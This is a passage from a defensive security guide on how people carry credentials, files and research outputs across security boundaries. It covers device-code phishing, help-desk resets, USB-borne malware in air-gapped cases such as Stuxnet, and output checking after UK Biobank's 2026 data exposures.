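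The guide claims a significant reduction in risk for six of its nine example attacks. Both devices need Bluetooth, an internet connection and recent software, which rules out many older televisions and printers. A user colluding with the attacker could relay the radio signal, though the guide leaves collusion aside. On a capable whiteboard, a designer can combine passkey sign-in with ordinary browser-based authorisation and avoid device codes.

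Staff with passkeys can still be tricked into giving an attacker access if the sign-in service accepts device codes. An employee could use a passkey on the provider's genuine page and then approve an attacker's device. The passkey protects the sign-in but not the approval that follows, so the organisation has to restrict device codes as well.

#### What formal analysis adds

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend *formal analysis*, in which analysts describe a protocol, its surroundings and its security goals mathematically and then try to prove that the goals hold. This can reveal attacks nobody has thought of and can rule out every attack within the limits of the model, but real products contain details and errors that the model leaves out.

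Two of the analyses they review found the same attack in different cross-device protocols. In a 2022 study of a system in which users vouch for their own identity, the researchers added a component that links the two devices before sign-in begins, and showed that the attack then fails in the model. Researchers studying the other protocol that year showed that the attack fails if the user is careful.

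Both results are valid, but the first is far more useful to a designer because an engineer can build and test a component that links the devices. A "careful user" in a mathematical model makes the right comparison every time, and the research on rare threats gives little reason to expect that from people. This assumption is worth looking for first in any security proof for a cross-device sign-in, since it may contain the hardest part of the problem.

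### Blocking, restricting or monitoring

An organisation that buys its sign-in service from Microsoft or another provider cannot redesign the protocol, but it can decide whether to accept device codes. It can start by checking the sign-in log. If a few months of records contain no legitimate use of device codes, blocking them should cause almost no disruption.

In Microsoft's service, administrators do this through Conditional Access, which sets rules for who may sign in, from where and how. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* notes that Microsoft released a ready-made blocking rule in 2025. Huntress also found that around a quarter of those who had paid for Conditional Access had not set it up. This is one vendor's observation, but it suggests that some organisations could remove the risk with a tool they already have.

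Taiwo and Dubree report that these attacks often get past Conditional Access because the sign-in comes through a legitimate Microsoft page. A rule that checks for suspicious sign-ins may therefore find nothing. This doesn't contradict Huntress's advice, because a rule that refuses every device code does not depend on telling good ones from bad.

Huntress warns that blocking device-code sign-in can interfere with registering new devices, and some meeting-room equipment needs a device code when it is first set up. In those cases an organisation can restrict the method instead. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man (2025) recommends allowing it only from trusted devices or networks. For equipment that needs a code only once, a tighter option is to permit the method for one installer's account on the day of installation and then remove the exception, because permanent exceptions tend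 to stay in place after the equipment is gone.

The remaining option is to keep device codes and monitor their use, which works better when legitimate use is rare. A company that installs one meeting-room device a month should see about one device code sign-in a month, and someone can telephone the employee behind any additional one. A software company whose developers use the method daily, including to sign in AI coding agents, may see hundreds, and whoever reads the log has to find the malicious sign-in among them. Monitoring newly registered devices is more manageable, because most employees rarely add one. Either way, the attacker has access from the moment of approval until somebody acts, so monitoring is a poor substitute for restricting device codes on important accounts.

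### Recovering after a mistaken approval

When an employee reports that they may have approved the wrong device, changing the password may not remove the attacker's access, though that is the help desk's instinctive response. The attacker never stole the password in this attack. A service checks the password at sign-in and accepts the token after that. Whether a password change also cancels existing tokens depends on the service and its settings.

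According to KBY Technologies, each device that Huntress counted in November gives the attacker a way back into the account even after the password changes. Huntress counted 468 devices on 326 accounts, so some accounts had more than one, and an administrator who deletes a single device may leave others in place.

| What the attacker may have | Why a password change may not remove it | What to do |
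|---|---|---|
| Access token | It works without the password until it expires | Cancel it and end open sessions |
| Refresh token | It can produce new access tokens | Revoke every refresh token for the account |
| Registered device | The service treats it as belonging to the user | Compare all registered devices with those the user actually owns; delete the rest |
| Email rules created in the account | They run inside the mailbox without a new sign-in | Inspect and remove them |

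Revoking a token does not always end access immediately. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the sign-in service invalidate every token issued in response to a code used in an attack and notify the services that accept those tokens. This works only with services built to receive such notices or to check a token's status. A service that checks only the token itself keeps accepting it until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues accept that connecting every older system may be impractical and suggest starting with the most critical. An organisation should find out in advance which of its systems ignore revocation, because an attacker keeps access to those systems at least until the token expires.

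An employee who approves the wrong device sees a normal sign-in and may not doubt it until later. Recovery therefore starts sooner if employees can report doubts easily and without getting into trouble.

### When the help desk resets an account

Stricter sign-in creates more ways for legitimate users to lose access. An employee who loses the phone that held their passkey cannot sign in, and may be unable to use the automatic recovery page for the same reason. They call the help desk, where an agent can issue a new password or remove the old phone from the account so that the employee can register another.

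The agent's decision can override every protection described so far. If a telephone call is enough to get a passkey replaced, an attacker can bypass the original, so an account is only as secure as its easiest recovery method.

This is a manual crossing in which the agent hands over a credential and vouches that the caller receiving it owns the account. At a large company, the agent has probably never heard the account owner's voice. An outsider may be able to find out an employee number, a date of birth and a manager's name, so asking for them doesn't reliably confirm who is calling. Unless the agent has a better way to compare the caller with the account owner, the crossing fails the vouching test.

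Several procedures offer such a comparison. The agent can hang up and call a number that the personnel department recorded earlier, if nobody can change that number during the same call. The employee's manager can confirm the request after speaking to the employee, if the agent finds the manager through the company directory rather than the caller. An employee near an office can show identification in person. None of these works for everyone. The recorded number may belong to the lost phone, the manager may be on a flight, and some staff live hundreds of kilometres from an office. A help desk needs at least two of these procedures, and a rule that the caller waits if none is available.

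The waiting makes the rule hard to keep. A locked-out employee is losing working time and may be upset, and the agent's job is to get people working again. If calling back adds three minutes and a desk handles 40 resets a day, the check takes two hours of staff time daily. An employer that judges agents by how quickly they close calls gives them a reason to skip the check.

Clorox, the US maker of bleach and other household products, sued the IT services company Cognizant in a California court in July 2025 over a cyberattack two years earlier. Cognizant ran the service desk that Clorox employees called for help with passwords. Clorox's complaint alleges that an attacker phoned the desk posing as an employee, and that agents gave the caller passwords and reset multi-factor authentication without checking the caller's identity. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million.

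Cognizant publicly rejected the accusation, saying that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the damage on Clorox's inadequate defences. Clorox's allegations in the complaint are one side's case and do not establish what happened on the calls or who should pay.

Clorox describes the agents as reviewers who had to establish a caller's identity before doing anything, while Cognizant describes a limited support service that was not responsible for the security of the wider system. Whichever company is right, a contract for an outsourced help desk should name the check that must precede a reset, the record that proves the agent carried out the check, and the person who can authorise an exception. The client can then test the arrangement by having its own staff make unannounced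 calls.

It also makes sense to limit what an account can do just after a reset. For the first day, it could open email and ordinary files but not register further devices, change payment details or reach administrative systems. Meanwhile, the help desk can send a notice to every contact address already on file so that the real owner can object. Administrators' accounts should have a separate procedure that requires at least two agents to complete a reset, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can remove the restrictions on all other accounts.

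## Carrying files across an air gap

A stolen access token is useless against a system with no network connection, but the system still needs files from outside as long as it is in use. A pump controller at a waterworks needs new firmware (its built-in software) whenever the manufacturer fixes a fault. Operators have to change its settings, and engineers elsewhere want its logs. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a short guide for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, gives two examples of why portable media remain useful, which are moving firmware in and log data out. An offline cluster for training AI models needs similar transfers.

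The same drive often carries files in both directions. An engineer copies an update onto a USB drive at an office computer, walks to the control room and installs it. While the drive is still plugged in, the engineer saves the week's logs to it, then returns to the office and emails them to the manufacturer. The engineer is vouching for everything on the drive after seeing only a list of file names. Data can now travel both ways between the controller and the internet, with a delay of a few hours or days, even though the network diagram shows no connection between them.

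### The US military, 2008

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program inside the military's classified networks that was trying to send messages out. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reconstructs the episode from interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew of the operation. The program had reached the network that the defence and state departments use for secret material, and another that carries top-secret intelligence. Officials said no evidence emerged that it had contacted its makers or sent them documents.

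Journalists reported in November 2008 that a thumb drive might have carried a virus into a classified system. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, officially disclosed the breach in a magazine article in August 2010. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that he called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. In a later talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, Lynn said it happened in the Middle East when a thumb drive was being used to move data from unclassified networks to classified ones. He added that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

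According to Lynn, the carrier was doing an ordinary job. Nakashima describes a likely scenario in which a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan used a drive at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine. Neither account is certain, because investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never found the first infected drive.

Officials also disagreed about whether anyone had aimed the program at the military. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. But Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reported that some of the troops who had contained the program found this hard to support, and described it as a variant of a fairly harmless three-year-old worm. According to Nakashima, it had circulated on the internet for months without causing alarm. If the troops were right, a common worm may have reached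 a network holding battle plans by accident, on drives that people carried from computers that were online.

#### The removable-media ban

On 14 November 2008, US Strategic Command banned thumb drives and all other removable storage, as Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008) reported. Officers in the field objected, because many used the drives to download combat imagery or share reports after an operation. New infections declined in early 2009, but technicians were also taking infected computers offline and reformatting them at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the ban contributed.

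The Defense Department's ban on USB drives lasted 15 months. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) called it unpopular and "potentially unenforceable", and noted that people needed the drives in places with little or no bandwidth. The order that replaced it in February 2010 allowed only drives the government had bought and inventoried, and only for essential operations. *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) adds that units received kits for scanning the drives and that users faced random audits.

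Strategic Command's deputy commander expected some units to decline the new permission, because their people had learned to move data in other ways and were managing well. One benefit of the ban, then, was to show that some of the carrying had never been necessary. A site can check for unnecessary carrying with less disruption by suspending the use of drives for two weeks, offering an approved alternative and recording who asks for an exception.

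### Stuxnet, 2009–2010

Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to SecurityWeek, most people believe the United States and Israel created it. Investigators have good evidence about which organisations it infected first, but reports conflict on how it then got into the plant.

The good evidence comes from Stuxnet's own files. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* explains that each copy listed, in order, the computers it had already infected, so researchers could trace the infection back. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 files, which led to five Iranian companies that developed industrial control systems or supplied parts for them. One made enrichment centrifuges. Kaspersky infers that the attackers expected these firms to exchange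 data with customers such as Natanz. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an analysis that similarly argues that the attackers avoided the plant's own defences by infecting contractors who had legitimate access and weaker security.

A USB drive probably didn't start the Stuxnet outbreak. The attackers finished the 2009 version only hours before it infected a computer at the first company, which Kaspersky thinks was too little time for anyone to deliver a drive. But that company was an outside supplier, so this doesn't explain how Stuxnet crossed into Natanz.

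Journalists have published at least three accounts of that crossing, all of which depend on what people told them.

- Time's *Obama, Israel Behind Stuxnet Worm and Accelerated Iran Cyberattacks* summarises reporting by David Sanger of The New York Times. In this version the planners relied on thumb drives and on engineers, maintenance workers and others with access to the plant, some of them spies and some unwitting.
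- In 2019, Yahoo News reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who posed as a mechanic. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* says he either installed the program himself or infected another engineer's system.
- In 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a Dutch engineer instead and alleged that he had installed the program on a water pump. OODA Loop notes that it remains unclear how much he knew and exactly how the program got in.

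The accounts may each be partly true, since the attackers struck more than once and could have used several people. For someone designing a boundary, the main difference between the accounts is whether the carriers knew what they were carrying. An unwitting contractor will follow a rule to have every drive scanned, but a recruited one will skip the scan unless the machine inside refuses unscanned drives. Because nobody outside can say which kind of carrier got into Natanz, a plant that faces this sort of attacker should plan for both.

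### GoldenJackal, 2019–2024

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. ESET detected its tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. From May 2022 to March 2024, the group repeatedly targeted a national government organisation in a European Union country. It had tools for reaching air-gapped systems in both places. ESET considers it unusual for one group to build two separate toolsets for such systems within five years.

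In May 2022, ESET discovered tools that it could not link to any known group. The attackers then used a tool that resembled one Kaspersky had publicly described, and ESET followed that connection to identify the 2019 attack on the embassy. The embassy's isolation may have helped hide the attack, because security companies learn of new threats largely from reports that their products send over the internet, and an isolated computer sends none.

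ESET could not establish how the group first got into either organisation or attribute the group to a particular state. There is also no public account of the people who carried the drives or the work they were doing. The embassy attack depended on drives that went back and forth between an online computer and an isolated one. The engineer at the waterworks uses a drive in the same way, so it is reasonable to suspect that the embassy drives were used for routine file transfers, but nobody has confirmed it.

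### What the known cases have in common

ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malicious tools built to attack air-gapped networks. Every set used USB drives to move data in or out. ESET found no case, actual or suspected, in which attackers used a covert signal such as sound or light to cross the gap.

In most of the 17 cases, the attacker worked remotely, compromising a computer with an internet connection. An employee then plugged a drive into that computer and later into an isolated one, unknowingly carrying the attack across. In rarer cases no online computer was involved, and ESET thinks someone on site must have prepared the drive and used it deliberately. The threat to an air gap therefore seems to come mainly from employees deceived into carrying the attack, and less often from colluding insiders.

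ESET also distinguishes attacks by what the person at the isolated computer had to do. Sometimes plugging in the drive was enough. In other cases the person had to open something that looked like an ordinary document or installer, or run the malicious program on purpose. Advice not to open suspicious files helps only when the person has to open or run a file, and even then it is weak because the file is on a drive that the carrier owns and trusts.

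Researchers study signals far more than these cases would justify. Mordechai Guri and his team at Ben-Gurion University have demonstrated many ways to pass information across an air gap without a drive. ESET believes organisations should first protect themselves against the methods attackers have already used, then consider those that remain theoretical.

The figure of 17 out of 17 calls for caution, first because it counts only the tools that investigators found. Even if those were a random sample, about 16% of all such tools could use something other than USB drives, and there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none of them among the 17. The sample probably isn't random either, because a malicious file on a drive leaves evidence, unlike a burst of sound. Second, the NSA has reportedly reached offline computers by radio. Sanger told PBS that the agency's technology uses a small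 transmitter placed in, for example, a thumb drive or a circuit board. ESET acknowledges alleged sightings of covert signals but says that no case has had a public, peer-reviewed analysis.

ESET's priorities still seem right for nearly every organisation. Somebody has to bring a doctored drive or circuit board to the computer, and most of the laboratory techniques work only if the attacker's software is already running on the isolated machine. Controlling what people carry in therefore also makes signals harder to use. Shielding a room against radio would make little sense while visitors can plug in their own drives.

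### Do people plug in drives they find?

The best-known experiment on USB drives tested a different danger, in which an attacker leaves a drive for somebody to pick up. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues dropped 297 drives around the University of Illinois in April 2015. Some were unlabelled, some had keys or a return address attached, and others were labelled "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The files contained a link to an image on the researchers' server, so the researchers could tell when someone opened a file on an online computer.

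People took 290 of the drives and opened files on 135. The researchers therefore estimate that between 45% and 98% of the drives ended up in a computer. The upper figure assumes that everyone who took a drive plugged it in. It looks too high, because the researchers say nobody had connected 36 of the 54 drives that finders returned. Subtracting those 36 lowers the maximum to about 86%. The lower figure is firmer and still serious. The first connection came within six minutes of a drop, and half of the recorded ones came within about seven hours.

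Tempting labels made little difference. People opened files on 50% of the drives marked as confidential or as exam solutions, compared with 45% of the unlabelled ones. Drives with a return address had the lowest rate, 29%, perhaps because finders had another way to reach the owner. A gap of that size could also be due to chance.

Of the 62 people who completed a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive and 18% mentioned curiosity. The researchers suspect that people exaggerated their good intentions, and the files they opened give some support to this. Among participants who found drives that seemed to belong to a private individual, 33 agreed to share their data. Fourteen of them opened the owner's résumé, which would help them find the owner, but 13 opened holiday photographs that were no use for this.

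Most respondents took no precautions. Five tried the drive on a computer they didn't mind losing or on university equipment to protect their own. One of them wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer." At a workplace with an isolated network, the same instinct could lead someone to try an unknown drive on a computer inside that network.

The experiment took place on one campus, and 54 of the 62 respondents were students. Tischer and colleagues cite a commercial study that dropped 200 drives in four cities and found a rate of only 17%, so the 45% rate does not generalise to other places. More importantly, the carriers in most of the attacks in ESET's review used drives that already belonged to them or their organisation, not drives they had found. Teaching staff never to plug in a stranger's drive addresses a real danger, but the engineer at the waterworks can follow that rule and still carry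 malware into the control room.

### A procedure for bringing a file in

File transfers are usually less frequent than sign-in codes and approval requests. A plant that takes in one update a month and sends out logs every week makes 64 crossings a year. Assuming a careful transfer takes 25 minutes, that is under 27 hours of work a year. Most organisations can spare that time, so they have less excuse for relying on the carrier's impression of a drive.

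NIST groups its recommended controls by type. The table below lists the main ones in the order they would apply to a file and adds a few steps based on the incidents.

| Step | What a machine can settle | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the file is needed | Whether an open work order mentions it | Whether the work justifies a crossing |
| Obtain it from a verified source | Whether the download came from an address on the approved list | Which suppliers belong on the list |
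| Check its signature | Whether the file is exactly what the key's holder signed | Whether the key really belongs to the supplier |
| Scan it on a separate station | Whether it matches known malware or a forbidden file type | What to do with a file the scanner cannot read |
| Copy it to dedicated or write-once media | Whether the drive is registered and holds only the approved file | Whether the drive has stayed in the right hands |
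| Move it one way | Whether anything can flow back | Whether something does need to come out, and how |
| Log the transfer | Who moved which file, on which drive and when | Whether the pattern of transfers makes sense |

#### Need and source

The easiest way to avoid the risk of a crossing is not to make it. Manufacturers often release updates that add features a plant doesn't use, and an isolated controller may not need them. A security fix is harder to judge, because the flaw it repairs may be out of an attacker's reach on an isolated network, or may be just what malware on a drive would exploit. ESET counted more than ten critical flaws in ten years in how Windows handles one type of file that such malware used, and Microsoft patched all of them. A site that skips updates to avoid crossings can therefore make its remaining crossings more dangerous. Someone who understands the equipment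 has to decide whether an update is needed, and should do so before anyone downloads it.

NIST recommends that organisations forbid portable media unless they have authorised a particular person to use it for a particular purpose. Authorising each use also makes the file's source easier to check. If the work order names the product and version, the engineer can fetch the file from the supplier's address in the organisation's own records. The engineer should not use an address from an email announcing an urgent update, because the sender may have invented both the address and the urgency.

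#### Signature

A *digital signature* lets a computer check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The supplier's software calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key that only the supplier should hold. The customer's computer calculates the hash again and uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if even one character of the file is different.

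NIST recommends a simpler version of this check, in which the recipient compares hashes after a file is transferred, for instance from the company that installs a system to the one that owns it. A hash can reveal damage or tampering on the way, but if the recipient gets it from the same web page as the file, an attacker who replaced one could replace the other. A signature avoids this problem if the recipient obtained the public key earlier and by another route.

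When files are digitally signed, someone has to confirm only once that a key belongs to the supplier, perhaps by telephoning a known contact and reading the key's fingerprint aloud. They can do this calmly, months before an urgent update arrives. After that, a machine can check the signature on every file, and the carrier no longer has to vouch for the contents.

The isolated side should repeat the check before installing anything, because the file may have changed at the scanning station or on the drive. A valid signature doesn't show that the file is safe. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of it with keys stolen from two companies, and an attacker inside a supplier may be able to get a harmful update signed in the normal way. Large sites sometimes install an update on a spare machine first and wait a few weeks, which gives other customers time to discover any problems.

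#### Scanning station

A scanning station is a computer that belongs to neither network and is used only to scan media. NIST advises scanning media before and after use with up-to-date software. Where the equipment can't run a scanner, as with many industrial controllers, it advises using an approved separate device.

Scanners are good at recognising malware that somebody has already analysed. The program that reached the US military in October 2008 had turned up on a NATO government's computers that June, and a Finnish security company had named it, so a well-maintained station would have had a reasonable chance of stopping it. GoldenJackal's embassy tools were custom-made, and nobody described them publicly until years after the attack, so a clean scan would have meant very little. Converting a document to a simpler format, such as plain text, can remove harmful content that a scanner would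 miss, but this doesn't work for firmware.

The station also addresses the risk from visiting contractors, a major concern since Stuxnet. Under NIST's guide, organisations should treat any device from another source as untrusted. A contractor can hand over a drive at the station, where staff copy only the approved file onto the site's own medium, so the contractor's drive never enters the control room.

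Since every drive on the site passes through the station, an infected station could contaminate all of them. Staff should restore it regularly from a known clean copy and keep it off both networks. They then have to update it by hand, which adds another crossing.

#### Dedicated and write-once media

In most of the cases ESET reviewed, the problem was something on the drive that the carrier had not put there. Checking the approved file's signature does not protect against a second, hidden file beside it. The isolated computer should therefore import only the file named in the work order and ignore everything else on the drive. Two NIST recommendations serve the same purpose: disabling Autorun, the feature that starts programs when someone inserts a drive, and permitting only listed devices and programs.

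NIST also suggests labelling each approved drive with who may use it, on which system and for what. Labels help honest people choose the right drive instead of picking up whatever is in the drawer. But they do not stop a tired engineer from using the control-room drive at an office computer, so they work best alongside software that rejects unregistered drives. That software may miss a modified USB drive, which can present itself to a computer as a different kind of device, according to 2014 research cited by Tischer and colleagues. Buying drives from a reliable supplier and locking them away reduces that risk, while scanning their files does not.

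A write-once disc is old-fashioned but in some ways better. Nobody can add anything to it once the engineer has finished recording, so it cannot carry stolen data out even if someone takes it back to the office. By ESET's definition, all the tools in its review needed a way to get information out. Write-once discs would have closed that route, as long as nobody also used a USB drive for the logs. They would not have prevented sabotage, which only requires getting malware in.

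#### One-way gateways

Where transfers are frequent, a *one-way gateway*, also called a data diode, can replace the drive. Its hardware carries data in a single direction. In a common design, only the sending side has a light source and only the other side has a receiver, so no software fault or mistaken setting can reverse the flow.

The right direction for a one-way gateway depends on what the site is protecting. A waterworks mainly needs to keep its pumps running, so a gateway that only sends data out suits it well. Engineers get their logs continuously, nothing can come in through the link, and 52 of the 64 yearly crossings are no longer needed. An office that holds secret documents needs a gateway that lets files in and nothing out. Harmful files can still enter through it, so the signature check and the scan remain necessary.

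Some sites need traffic both ways and install two one-way gateways side by side. This creates a two-way connection, so the site's safety again depends on inspecting what passes through. With a single one-way gateway, the receiving side can't report a missing file. The sender usually has to transmit data more than once, and somebody inside has to notice when an expected delivery doesn't arrive. If deliveries fail often, staff will go back to carrying drives. The analysis that Schneier quotes mentions data diodes among the defences that Stuxnet's makers could bypass by going through the contractors, so a gateway protects a site only if the other routes in are closed.

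Data that leaves on purpose needs its own check. An engineer can usually tell whether a pump log is harmless, but results from a research enclave need trained reviewers. Technical limits on copying matter most against people who intend to break the rules. Nakashima points out that the defences built after 2008 did not stop someone from taking a huge amount of material from a classified network and giving it to WikiLeaks. The government charged an Army intelligence analyst with doing this. Scanning drives for malware would not have helped, because the files were genuine.

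#### Log and exceptions

NIST recommends recording the user, the drive's serial number and the date and time, and setting alerts for when someone inserts a drive or transfers data. Adding the file's hash would help the site find every machine that received an update if the supplier later announces that it was harmful. The military's investigators had to gather thousands of drives partly because they had no record of where each one had been. Someone outside the isolated network should be able to read the log, since an infected machine may be unable to raise an alarm that anybody will see.

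People will sometimes want to skip the procedure. Suppose a pump fails at three in the morning and the manufacturer's emergency fix doesn't pass the signature check. The file may be malicious, or the manufacturer may have changed its key without telling anyone. The engineer on duty cannot tell which by looking at the file. A sound procedure gives the engineer the manufacturer's telephone number from the site's own records, names a second person who can authorise an exception, and provides a way to run the pump by hand in the meantime. Without these, the engineer will probably install the unchecked file rather than let the street flood.

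## Moving data and results through secure enclaves

Research results are harder to judge than pump logs, because a table that looks harmless can reveal something about one person. Before findings leave a secure research enclave, reviewers check that they reveal nothing about individuals, a step called *output checking*.

### One project, from approval to release

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether people with a rare kidney disease are unusually likely to need treatment for depression. Most of the procedure in this example comes from rules that UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, described in a report on its own security failure (UK Biobank, 2026).

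The university first applies for approval. It summarises the research, names the researchers and signs a contract not to pass the data on. UK Biobank's staff check each applicant's background and run the names through sanctions-checking software. They can confirm that someone works at a real university, but not what that person will do with the data.

Next, the researchers upload their programs and any extra data they need, such as a list of diagnosis codes. This carries the same risks as bringing a file across an air gap. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the charity is adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

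The researchers then sign in and run their analysis. When they finish, one of them selects files to take out and describes them as results. In an enclave with output checking, a reviewer reads the files and approves or refuses the release. The team then publishes a paper, often with the computer code behind it, since many journals now ask for the code too.

| Stage | What a person carries | What they vouch for | Can they check it? |
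|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | An application | The team will do the research it describes | Identities and past work, yes; intentions, no |
| Upload | Programs and extra data | The files do only what the analysis needs | Mostly, if they wrote the files themselves |
| Sign-in | A credential | Only its owner is using it | Only if the owner never shares it |
| Release request | Selected files | The files hold results and no individual records | Yes |
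| Output checking | An approval | The results identify nobody | Only in part |
| Publication | A paper and its code | No data is mixed in with the code | Yes, preferably with software |

Many enclaves organise their protections around the *Five Safes*, a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank adopted it, but its entry for "safe outputs" was a review of researchers' publications, which appear long after the files behind them have left the enclave. The privacy campaign group medConfidential observed in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) that UK Biobank seemed to have no output checking, and events in April proved the group right.

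### What an output checker looks for

The kidney team asks to release the first two rows of figures below. Another team, which grouped ages slightly differently, has already published the third. All the numbers are invented.

| Figures | People with the disease | Of these, treated for depression |
|---|---|---|
| A: aged 80 and over | 1 | 1 |
| B: aged 40 to 64 | 52 | 19 |
| C: aged 40 to 63, already published | 51 | 18 |
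| B minus C: aged 64 | 1 | 1 |

A checker should refuse row A at once, because anyone who knows an 82-year-old volunteer with this disease would learn from it that the volunteer has been treated for depression. A rule against releasing counts below ten, for example, would block the row.

Rows B and C both pass the same rule and look harmless, but subtracting C from B leaves one person aged 64, who has also had treatment for depression. Statisticians call this *differencing*, and it can happen even when neither team has done anything wrong.

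Rounding can hide the difference between rows B and C. UK Biobank tells researchers who round their counts to use a base of at least five. With a base of five, both rows become 50 people with 20 treated. But if the treated counts had been 18 and 17, they would have become 20 and 15. A count that rounds to 20 is at least 18, and one that rounds to 15 is at most 17, so a reader could still deduce that at least one person aged 64 had been treated.

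Researchers can also delete small counts, as long as the totals don't reveal them. If the visible age groups add up to 113 and the table gives a total of 114, the deleted count is 1. UK Biobank therefore asks researchers to leave deleted counts out of their totals. For websites that let visitors browse summary statistics, it sets a much higher minimum of 100 people in each cell.

A checker can spot a small count by reading the table. But a checker who sees only that table can't vouch that it is safe from differencing, because the risk comes from comparing it with a table somebody else released. The enclave can help by keeping a searchable record of everything it has released, but another enclave may have released figures about the same patients.

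Some outputs are practically impossible to check by reading. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, which wrote the 2026 report, warned that people might be able to prompt an AI model trained on participants' records into reproducing those records. A trained model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, and a reviewer cannot tell by reading them whether the model can reproduce somebody's medical history.

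### Checking by hand and by software

Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take around 80 full-time staff. If each works 150 hours a month, that is about 2.4 hours of checking per researcher each month. The charity made this forecast before it had a checking service, and it doesn't show how long researchers would wait.

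It is also unclear how many disclosures those 80 people would miss. In its tender notice for an automated system, *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), UK Biobank argued that manual checking is costly and not failsafe, but gave no error rate. Most research outputs are presumably harmless, so checkers, like baggage screeners looking for weapons, have the difficult task of spotting something rare.

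Software can take over the more mechanical tests. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), a British project, developed tools that test a table for small counts and similar problems while the researcher is producing it. The researcher can correct the table immediately, and the human checker receives it with the test results. On OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying English patients' medical records, researchers write their programs using made-up data, and the platform runs them on the real records. Researchers see summary results but don't browse the records, so they have much less to copy. People still make decisions about the outputs under both approaches.

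UK Biobank's planned software will rate each file green for release, red for refusal or amber for unclear. If the software settled 90% of requests, and the rest took the average time to check, the charity would need about eight checkers instead of 80. Unclear cases will probably take longer than average, which would raise the number of checkers needed.

The rating will depend on how much a file might reveal and on a confidence score for the researcher. That score will also determine how people review amber files. Giving trusted researchers an easier path saves time, but anyone who borrows a trusted colleague's account also gets that colleague's score. Borrowed accounts played a part in at least two of the exports that UK Biobank investigated in 2026. It would be safer to use the score only to add scrutiny, never to relax a test of the file itself.

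### Data published by mistake

In UK Biobank's first series of exposures, during 2025, some researchers accidentally included participants' data when they posted code on public websites, mainly GitHub. Journals were encouraging researchers to share their code. The records had no names or addresses, but they described individual people, and only approved researchers should have had them.

The charity responded with legal notices demanding that GitHub remove the files. A BMJ editorial, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, reported at least 80 notices. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, a privacy researcher posting as Cynddl (2026) counted 110 by 23 April, covering 197 code collections by 170 developers. These counts don't show how many participants' records were exposed.

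In March 2026 UK Biobank's chief executive told participants that the charity had no evidence of anyone being unwillingly identified in 14 years (Collins, in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*). This is some reassurance, but someone who identifies a participant from their record has no reason to tell the charity.

The underlying problem was that UK Biobank had let researchers download the data to their own computers. From 2012 to mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects did so and promised to delete the records afterwards. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that the records were deleted. If the records are on the same computer as the code, a researcher can easily publish both.

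UK Biobank introduced compulsory training, daily automated scans for misplaced data, and penalties. It suspended a major US university because one of the university's researchers had been careless. Under UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, researchers had to review all their old code by 30 April 2026, and must now run new files through an auditing tool before posting them on GitHub. The tool is the most promising of these measures because it does a tedious comparison while a mistake can still be stopped, but it cannot recover copies that strangers have already made.

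### Data exported for sale

The second exposure was deliberate. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records. One advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses.

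Lead researchers at two Chinese hospitals told UK Biobank that someone had used a registered researcher's account to export data. They said it was a postgraduate not registered on the project at one hospital and a temporary employee at the other. UK Biobank could not independently verify these explanations, and its report does not establish whether the account owners knew what was happening. The third listing remains partly unexplained.

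Since August 2024, the platform had blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied. But researchers need to take their findings away, so it still let them download files they had created. UK Biobank believes the people responsible modified participants' data and then exported it. The charity's rules prohibited this and its training covered the rules, but no person or program checked that a file described as results actually contained results.

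This transfer needed an independent check because the person vouching for the file knew what was in it and also wanted it released. Borrowed logins are a familiar workaround among honest staff, but they also make a dishonest colleague harder to identify.

The platform had no output checker, so the incident provides no evidence about how easily a person in that role could be fooled. UK Biobank's committee expects output checking, whether manual or automatic, to make a repeat impossible. It should certainly stop a table with half a million rows. For smaller disclosures, the committee's confidence seems premature until the charity has measured how many its checkers and software miss.

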